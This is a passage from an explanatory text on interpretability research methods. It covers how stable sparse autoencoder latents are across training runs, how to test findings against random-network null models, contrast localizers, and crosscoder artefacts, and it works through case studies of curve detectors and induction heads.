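| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
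| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match across three runs | Under 2% |

The last two rows are for the same model and layer. The matching rule explains only part of the gap, since fewer than 10 percent of Jedryszek and Crook's latents had a match even when they compared decoders alone. Their dictionary was twice as large, and they trained it differently.

The number of runs also affects which latents count as stable. In a study with three seeds, a latent that reappears 80 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance (0.8²) of matching in both other runs, so it will usually count as stable. If a study makes 95 comparisons and requires a match in 95 percent of them, the same latent will almost never qualify.

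No simple correction would make the figures comparable. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary to 65,536 latents, the unstable share at layer 7 rose from 6 to 47 percent in Pythia 160M but fell from 8 to 5 percent in GPT-2. The share also differed by layer. In GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, it was 22 percent at layer 4 and 3 percent at layer 10.

The amount of training data also has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 percent of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29 percent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error might stop training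 long before the latents had stabilized.

Two stability figures are comparable only if the model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity, training data, number of runs and matching rule all match. Comparisons within one study are much safer because most of these stay fixed. For example, allowing more active latents made TopK SAEs less stable in experiments by both Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues.

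### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

If a researcher trains a larger SAE, a latent may return as several narrower ones, which is called *splitting*. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, one active on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes text. The original latent has no single counterpart, although the larger SAE still represents what that latent responded to.

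*Absorption* leaves gaps in what a latent detects. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both could activate on "lion", but activating only one is sparser. If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the "starts with L" component, the SAE can leave the general latent inactive. The general latent then detects words that start with L, except "lion" and any others with their own latents. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, because longer training increases absorption but also makes the SAEs more alike.

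Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find *canonical* units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the latent's information and was now counting it twice. They found both kinds of latent. As an example of the first kind, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar.

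Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, while large ones can merge separate features into single latents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features.

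The usual recurrence test may match two latents that represent different things. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of equal length at right angles. A "blue square" latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each, so it counts as a match for "blue" at a threshold of 0.7.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder directions of a large SAE. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. A latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. When GPT-4o mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly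 on GPT-2.

However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the decoder directions. Part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein, and being able to divide a direction into meaningful parts is not evidence that the model builds the direction from those parts. The experiment shows that dictionary size affects whether a researcher gets "Einstein" as one candidate or several. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

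### Is there one right dictionary?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a main goal. If the latents change with every seed, nobody can reuse earlier descriptions of them, and any circuit built from them is hard to replicate. They also think researchers have become too pessimistic about consistency.

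Their theoretical argument relies on sparsity. If every activation is a sum of at most k dictionary entries, and no two such sums give the same activation, then with enough suitable examples only one dictionary fits perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its entries. This would rule out the choice of bases in the three-dimensional example, which ignored sparsity. But real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the number of examples in the theorem is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. That is 940,800 for 3 active latents out of 16, and far more than any collection of text could supply for 64 out of 16,384.

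The theorem may require more data than SAEs need in practice. On artificial data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features, its best matches still had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but latents from two runs had an average cosine of only 0.77 with each other. Because there were more latents than features, each run could represent the same feature in several ways.

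Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M with the settings that gave the highest consistency, and matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This does not mean that 80% of latents recurred. The average was 0.51 for the latents that were active least often and 0.96 for those active most often. Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues' average includes rarely active latents, which were more common in their ReLU SAEs.

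Others see disagreement between seeds as a natural result of the concepts SAEs describe. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE bases. The days of the week are a possible example, since one group of latents in GPT-2 represents them as points around a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and no pair of axes in that plane describes a perfect circle better than another. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features.

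Both positions can be right about different latents. In GPT-2, about half the latents come back in nearly every run, so it makes sense to expect these to recur and to be suspicious when they don't. For latents that don't come back but span a subspace that does, the subspace is a better candidate than any one latent in it. Song and colleagues list subspace agreement among the broader kinds of consistency that researchers still need to define. A stable latent may still combine several concepts, since training creates the same pressure to merge "blue" and "square" with every seed.

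### Training for stability

Researchers have also tried to make SAEs more stable, but this usually makes them worse in other ways. The simplest option is to change the design. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs at similar sparsity, a ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents, while 10 percent of a TopK SAE's latents were unstable. But the ReLU SAE explained 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but made reconstruction much worse.

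Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions among those that fit. In Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that recurred under their strict rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But about 90 percent of the latents collapsed to zero, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test whether an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would do as well.

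Their penalty also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3 to 13.0 percent, but these figures cover only latents for which a language model produced a valid description. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled latents had one; with it, only 185 of 300 did. If steering failed for all of the other 115, the rate with the penalty would be 8 percent, so the improvement may be small.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the loss in reconstruction by pooling latents from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. It explained almost as much variation as an ordinary SAE and did slightly better on two standard tests and slightly worse on two. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number was enough. Some of the chosen latents also became less reproducible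 during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Greater agreement between dictionaries after such training is not always better evidence. If several bases are equally good and a penalty always favours the same one, the dictionaries will agree whether or not the model uses that basis. A circuit selection rule that always breaks ties the same way can create agreement for the same reason.

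## Ruling out artefacts of the method

A candidate feature or circuit can appear in every run and still be an artefact of the method, because some methods produce much the same result from almost any network. To check for this, researchers run the method on a network that can't contain what they are looking for.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with a method that was standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. They had mistakenly tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about ten will pass.

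*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is BERT, an older language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the main directions in which this model's activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

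Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations, as it would have for the salmon. It doesn't help when a probe does much better than chance on a trained network but would do equally well on a random one.

### Comparing the result with null models

A *null model* is a network without the structure in question. The researcher chooses a measure, such as a probe's accuracy, and builds B null models. She then runs the whole method on each of them and computes

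p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe is 82 percent accurate on the trained model, and probes on 4 of 99 random networks are at least as accurate. Then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to count the trained model itself. If training made no difference, the trained model would be equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would have a 5 percent chance of being in the top five.

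With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 19 null models are enough to reach 0.05 in a single test. If a researcher tests twelve layers and divides 0.05 by 12 to correct for this, the threshold for each layer is about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models to reach. She can instead compare the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each null model, which accounts for the choice of layer without a further correction.

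*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. A probe on a random network can still learn which words go with good reviews, because the network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors.

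Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, perform better on BERT than on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word at each position, which random layers preserve.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The null models for this probe kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above those of the null models. The gap is therefore very reliable, but it is small compared with the R² from the embeddings alone.

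### What random weights rule out

The place-name experiment kept the embeddings because a comparison with a fully random network would have tested something else. The conclusion that can be drawn from beating a null model depends on what that model preserves.

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The result depends on training somewhere in the model |
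| All weights random except the embeddings | Also what the model learned about single words | The trained layers add something |
| One layer random | Every other layer | Training that layer matters |
| Activations rotated at random | Everything a linear probe can read | The result depends on particular units |
| Labels shuffled | The model and its activations | The method found more than it can find in noise |

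Rotating the activations mixes every unit with the others, so it is a useful null for the claim that one unit represents truth. It is not useful for a claim about a direction, because the direction rotates along with the activations and an ordinary probe finds it just as easily.

Randomising all the weights rules out the possibility that the architecture, the text and the method would have produced the result without training, but it does not show that the result is about the right concept. The probe that learned the format of benchmark questions instead of evaluation awareness might well beat every random network, since a trained model probably represents format better than a random one.

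It also can't provide a reason to choose between two explanations that fit the trained model equally well, such as two circuits that each contain a different input of an OR gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help here, because the two circuits are the same size.

Some comparisons also use too weak a baseline. A random network can't write a sentence, so a direction that makes a chat model refuse will always produce more refusals than a random network does, and this difference is no evidence that the direction represents refusal.

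### Readable latents from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the embeddings. A third was Pythia before training. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

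They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model read passages in which a latent was active and wrote a description of it. The model then had to use the description to distinguish passages where the words that activated the latent were marked from passages where other words were marked. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

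The latents themselves differed between the trained and random models in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent active only on "small" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because many latents were active on one token or a few.

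A language model's description can make a latent seem more general than it is. One latent from a random network was active only on the word "small" in its three strongest examples, but the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size, or to nouns for things that have a size. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well. A researcher who wants to explain something the model learned should therefore check how many different tokens each latent is active on and how well it matches its description, rather than look at the average score.

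Random networks can have readable latents simply because text is already sparse. A passage contains only a few of the words in the vocabulary. If an activation is the sum of a few vectors, multiplying it by a random matrix gives the sum of a few other vectors, which an SAE can still separate. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether this matters more in transformers than the sparsity already in the text.

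On this account, the SAE correctly finds a direction for "small" in a random network, but that direction comes from the text and not from training. Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs may find more in trained models. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title places the problem in the scores. They mention a study of chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A possible explanation is that useful chess concepts are not sparse in the input the way words are.

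Descriptions carry some information about which latents recur in a trained model. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the descriptions of stable latents scored higher than those of unstable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy from the descriptions alone. But given the results from random networks, a high score is not enough to show that training produced a latent.

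### Randomising the autoencoder instead

The SAE can also produce artefacts, whatever network it is trained on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made part of the SAE random. In one baseline, they fixed each latent's direction at random and trained only the part that determines when the latent is active. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random and trained the directions and the activation thresholds. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8.

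The third baseline came closest to ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. It explained 79 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 percent for fully trained SAEs, and the descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well in a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others.

However, this is a weak null, because the latents could still learn a good deal. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its initial direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the initial one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

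With the stricter baselines, training mattered more. Explained variation fell to about 60 percent, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.63. But in a test of whether a single latent could detect a concept such as sentiment, random directions scored 0.70, the same as full training, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among 73,728 latents some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches a large dictionary for the best "deception latent" should run the same search on an SAE with random parts before she treats the latent's accuracy as meaningful.

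They also generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, particularly the rare ones.

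### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use a *localizer* to find the part of a person's brain that responds more to one kind of task than to a closely matched one. Like other subtractions, this comparison relies on pure insertion. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models, using a contrast designed to find the brain's language areas. Removing the units it identified seriously impaired the models on linguistic tasks. Their results for reasoning about other minds and for mathematics were preliminary.

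In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up those two cases in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for reasoning about minds, they compared 10 stories about a person with a false belief with 10 stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mind. To find units for mathematics, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 using numbers from 1 to 20.

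A unit here is one entry in the output of one transformer layer, averaged over the prompt. For each unit, the researchers computed

t = (average in the target condition − average in the control condition) / standard error.

The researchers set the 1 percent of units with the highest t-values to zero and tested the model on either three false-belief benchmarks or three mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, they repeated this for the 1 percent with the lowest t-values and for randomly chosen units.

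On all six benchmarks, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the others. On MATH, a set of text-based math problems, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random units. On all three belief benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than removing the belief units.

The bottom units have strongly negative t values because they respond more in the control condition. A unit that responds equally to both conditions has a t near zero. Jamaa and colleagues wrongly call the bottom units the least active, which makes the result for MATH seem very odd. For mathematics, these units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, so they could well be useful for mathematics.

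This explanation does not show that the localizer works, because the top units also mattered no more than random ones. The method would return units whatever the data. Llama 3.1 70B has about 655,000 units, so a rule that takes the top 1 percent returns about 6,550 even if someone divides the twenty stories between the two conditions at random. A direct check would be to shuffle the stories this way, select units again, and compare the damage.

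The comparison between belief units and arithmetic units is less clear. The arithmetic contrast used ten times as many prompts, so chance had less influence on which units it selected. Setting a unit to zero also disrupts the model more if the unit's usual value is far from zero, and neither localizer controls for that.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models and used a much larger set of 1,400 stories, written by GPT-5 and modelled on earlier brain-imaging experiments. They selected units by the absolute value of t and chose control units from those with t closest to zero, so the two studies can treat the same unit in opposite ways.

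| Unit | t | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher in belief stories | 6 | Selected | Selected |
| The same in both | 0 | Not used, except by chance | Control |
| Higher in control stories | −6 | Control | Selected |

Tsvilodub and colleagues chose units using 90 percent of the stories and checked whether those units still distinguished the two conditions in the other 10 percent. They repeated this ten times with different stories held out. Five of their eight localizers passed at least eight of the ten times. Stricter ones, which required a difference between every pair of target and control sets, passed five to seven times. GPT-5 also wrote the held-out stories, so a quirk of its writing that differed between conditions would have appeared in them too.

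Removing the selected units reduced performance on tasks about other minds by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, averaged over models and localizers. This was only 0.06 more than the effect of removing the control units, so about three quarters of the damage came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. The results were similar for tasks about what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Only three of the eight localizers selected units whose removal did more damage than removing their controls, and for one of those the difference was marginal.

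The units may not be specific to reasoning about minds either. In further tests on some of the models, removing them hurt tracking objects in a story about as much as it hurt reasoning about beliefs. Predicting where Sally will look for her toy also requires remembering where the toy was. So there is some evidence that localizers can find units that matter, but it is much weaker than the total damage suggests, and it doesn't show that the units have to do with minds.

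### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

To find out what further training changed in a model, researchers can give the same text to the model before and after that training and compare the activations. The prompts then can't differ in format or length, but the method of comparison can still create a spurious difference.

A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent has a single value, z, for a piece of text, but it has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. The usual training loss adds together the reconstruction errors in the two models and a sparsity penalty,

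α Σ z_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^tuned‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the base model, it looks like something that fine-tuning added.

The penalty can produce this pattern when both models have the feature. Suppose it has a strength of 0.5 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, and that z and α are both 1. A direction of length n in the base model costs

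(0.5 − n)² + n = 0.25 + n²,

which is smallest when n is zero. In the fine-tuned model the cost is (2 − n)² + n, which is smallest when n is 1.5. The crosscoder therefore reports a latent that exists only in the fine-tuned model, although the base model has the same feature at a quarter of the strength.

To correct this, the researcher takes the latent's direction from the fine-tuned model and finds, without a penalty, the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. In the example, the multiples are 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 for the base model and 2/1.5 = 4/3 for the fine-tuned one. Their ratio is 1/4, the true ratio of the strengths. For a feature that fine-tuning really added, the ratio would be zero.

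The penalty also does not encourage the crosscoder to use one latent for a feature that both models share. The penalty is 2α for a shared latent with a length of 1 in each model, and it is the same for two separate latents that each have a length of 1 in only one model. The separate latents would look like one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. A limit on the number of active latents, as in a TopK SAE, favours the shared latent because one latent uses less of the limit than two. This limit also does not penalise length, so it does not shrink weak features to zero.

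Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the problems strongly affected the standard crosscoder but had much less effect on one that limited the number of active latents. This limit may not remove every artefact. Korznikov and colleagues point out that their random baselines could also be applied to crosscoders, but they did not run that test.

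A simpler comparison subtracts the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and others did this on the first few tokens of unrelated text, for models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. When they steered with the difference, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can show what the fine-tuning data was about, even when the prompt is unrelated, but not how the model carries out a new behaviour or whether that behaviour depends on the difference. This trace of the training subject may be a side effect of training on such narrow data, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed it. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same base model for equally long on a different narrow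 subject. Any change from the base model that both fine-tuned models share can't be specific to either subject.

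## Deciding whether the object is settled enough to explain

A candidate that recurs and beats a null model can still be the wrong thing to explain. It may be part of something larger, or its function may differ from the one researchers attribute to it. Researchers have run into both problems over years of studying curve detectors (neurons in image classifiers) and induction heads (attention heads in language models).

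### Curve detectors

Figures in a 2013 paper suggested that some neurons respond to curved lines. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has a family of these neurons. Many researchers doubted that single neurons respond to anything so specific, and some thought that image classifiers rely mostly on texture.

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten of these neurons in one early layer. They pointed out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean that it responds to curves rather than to something correlated with them, that it responds to many kinds of curve, or that it does nothing else. They also claimed that the family covers every orientation. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set a network's weights by hand to copy what they thought the neurons did. The table lists the main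 evidence and the alternative that each result makes unlikely.

| Evidence | Result | Alternative it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to activate the neuron | They show curves, even when the procedure rewards variety | The neuron responds to something that only accompanies curves |
| Photographs that activate it | Good curves give strong responses and imperfect ones weaker responses | The optimised images are unlike anything the neuron normally responds to |
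| Drawn curves | It responds near one orientation, whatever the colour or brightness | It needs a particular colour or texture |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron stops responding, the next one starts | The ten neurons detect unrelated things |
| Weights into the neuron | They look for short pieces of curve along an arc | A second kind of input also drives it |
| Weights out of the neuron | Later detectors of circles and spirals use it | The model ignores the information |
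| Hand-built copy | It responds much as the real neurons do | The account of the weights leaves out something essential |

The researchers tested some alternatives separately. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Because the neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, the researchers could calculate how much each output contributed, and they found that the contributions came from the curves in the pictures. The neuron also responds weakly to straight edges, so it might have responded to any shape with the right orientation. When the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves, the neuron responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder.

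The neuron's weak responses are harder to interpret. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Strong responses came from images with curves, but most responses are weak, and he could see no curve in many of the images that produced them. When the researchers weighted images by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. They attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves he had missed, which the calculated contributions seemed to reveal. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the hypothesis to correct the data meant to test it. Olah and colleagues also do not rule out that some rare second stimulus activates these neurons.

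Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other image classifiers but called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reported curve detectors in a vision transformer, a different kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range.

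### Induction heads

An induction head is the second head in the circuit that continues repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) admit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they had first used the name loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They replaced this with a test in which the researcher gives the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit. The tokens are random, so the model can't succeed by recalling phrases from its training.

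Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score the attention part of this test with 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and their repetitions, r′₁ to r′₅₀:

S = (1/50) Σ a(r′_i → r_{i+1}),

where a is the share of its attention that the head gives, at the repeated token, to the token that followed the original. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Some heads are borderline cases of induction heads. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on attention but only 0.20 on copying. In multilingual text, it attends to the word in an earlier sentence that has the same meaning as the word that should come next, which helps the model translate. Olsson and colleagues count it as an induction head, but a strict cutoff for copying would exclude it.

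"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, and every one with more than one layer developed induction heads early in training. The heads recurred across model sizes and designs, but the study trained each model only once, so it did not test whether they recur across random seeds.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. When induction heads formed, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50,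 on geometric average.

Other changes in the model could have happened at the same time, so the researchers altered the architecture to let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which allowed a single layer to do what normally takes two. After this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and deeper ones showed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure.

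The researchers had no such ablations for their large models and described that evidence as correlational. They also named a possible confound. Induction heads may form when a model learns to combine layers, and combining layers could allow other mechanisms to form too.

### What function-vector heads changed

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Suppose a prompt gives ten words with their opposites and then an eleventh word. Some heads produce an output that represents the task "give the opposite", and adding that output to another prompt can make the model do the task without useful examples. To find these heads, the researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to get a corrupted prompt p̃, then replace one head's output with ā, its average on correct prompts. The head's score is

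S_FV = f(p̃ with ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y],

where f(·)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads on this score did not overlap with the top 2 percent of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two scores were still correlated, since in most models the top heads of each kind were around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

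This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. A spared head may do both jobs, so the experiment can't show that its induction behaviour contributes nothing.

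Part of the disagreement was about what in-context learning means. Researchers had been using the term both for predicting ordinary text better as it goes on and for learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues measured the first, as the difference in loss between two positions in a text. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with model size.

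Induction heads still count as an object because they pass the test on random tokens, but the claim about their role has changed. Model size also matters. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on task accuracy, so researchers who studied only models of that size could have missed the difference.

The relation between induction heads and function-vector heads is still unclear. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, though this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

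### Five decisions and the results that call for them

These histories and the earlier experiments suggest five things a researcher can do with a candidate after a round of tests.

| Decision | Result that calls for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | It recurs, tests have made the named alternatives unlikely, and the model uses it | Curve detectors |
| Split | An input or intervention affects one part without the other | Harmfulness and refusal |
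| Merge | Two candidates respond to the same inputs and can replace each other | Possibly function-vector heads and "symbolic induction heads" |
| Move to another level | The parts change between runs, but something they make up recurs | From latents to the subspace they span, or from edges to an algorithm |
| Drop | A null model gives an equally good result, or the effect disappears when a confound varies separately | The evaluation-awareness probe that had learned the format |

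It makes sense to look first for reasons to drop a candidate, because splitting an artefact is pointless. Sometimes only the label needs to change. A neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles, though they call this a judgement call.

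A neuron that responds to several things doesn't always need splitting. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activate it most contain whiskers, fur and shiny metal, not something cats and cars share, so its connections would be very hard to explain if it were treated as one feature. Another neuron responds to dogs' heads facing left or right, which the network detects along separate pathways and then combines. A researcher can treat this neuron as one object when explaining how the model recognises dogs, but needs both pathways to explain how it handles direction.

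The case for merging two candidates is usually weaker, because similar candidates may only be correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes symbolic induction heads, which help models continue abstract patterns. Like function-vector heads, they lie in the middle layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example, and affect how well models learn relations from examples. The paper concludes that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. But induction heads and function-vector heads also have a good deal in common, and Yin and Steinhardt still distinguished them by removing each kind while sparing the other. Doing the same with symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads, or exchanging their outputs, would give better evidence on whether to merge them.

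Even accepted objects can move to another level. The ten curve neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found SAE latents that fill several of them. These could be new detectors, but there is another possibility. Suppose the network represents a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron that prefers orientation φ could compute

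cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ,

which is largest when θ equals φ. Ten neurons with different values of φ would look like ten features, even though they all read the same two numbers, and a latent that filled a gap would be an eleventh reading.

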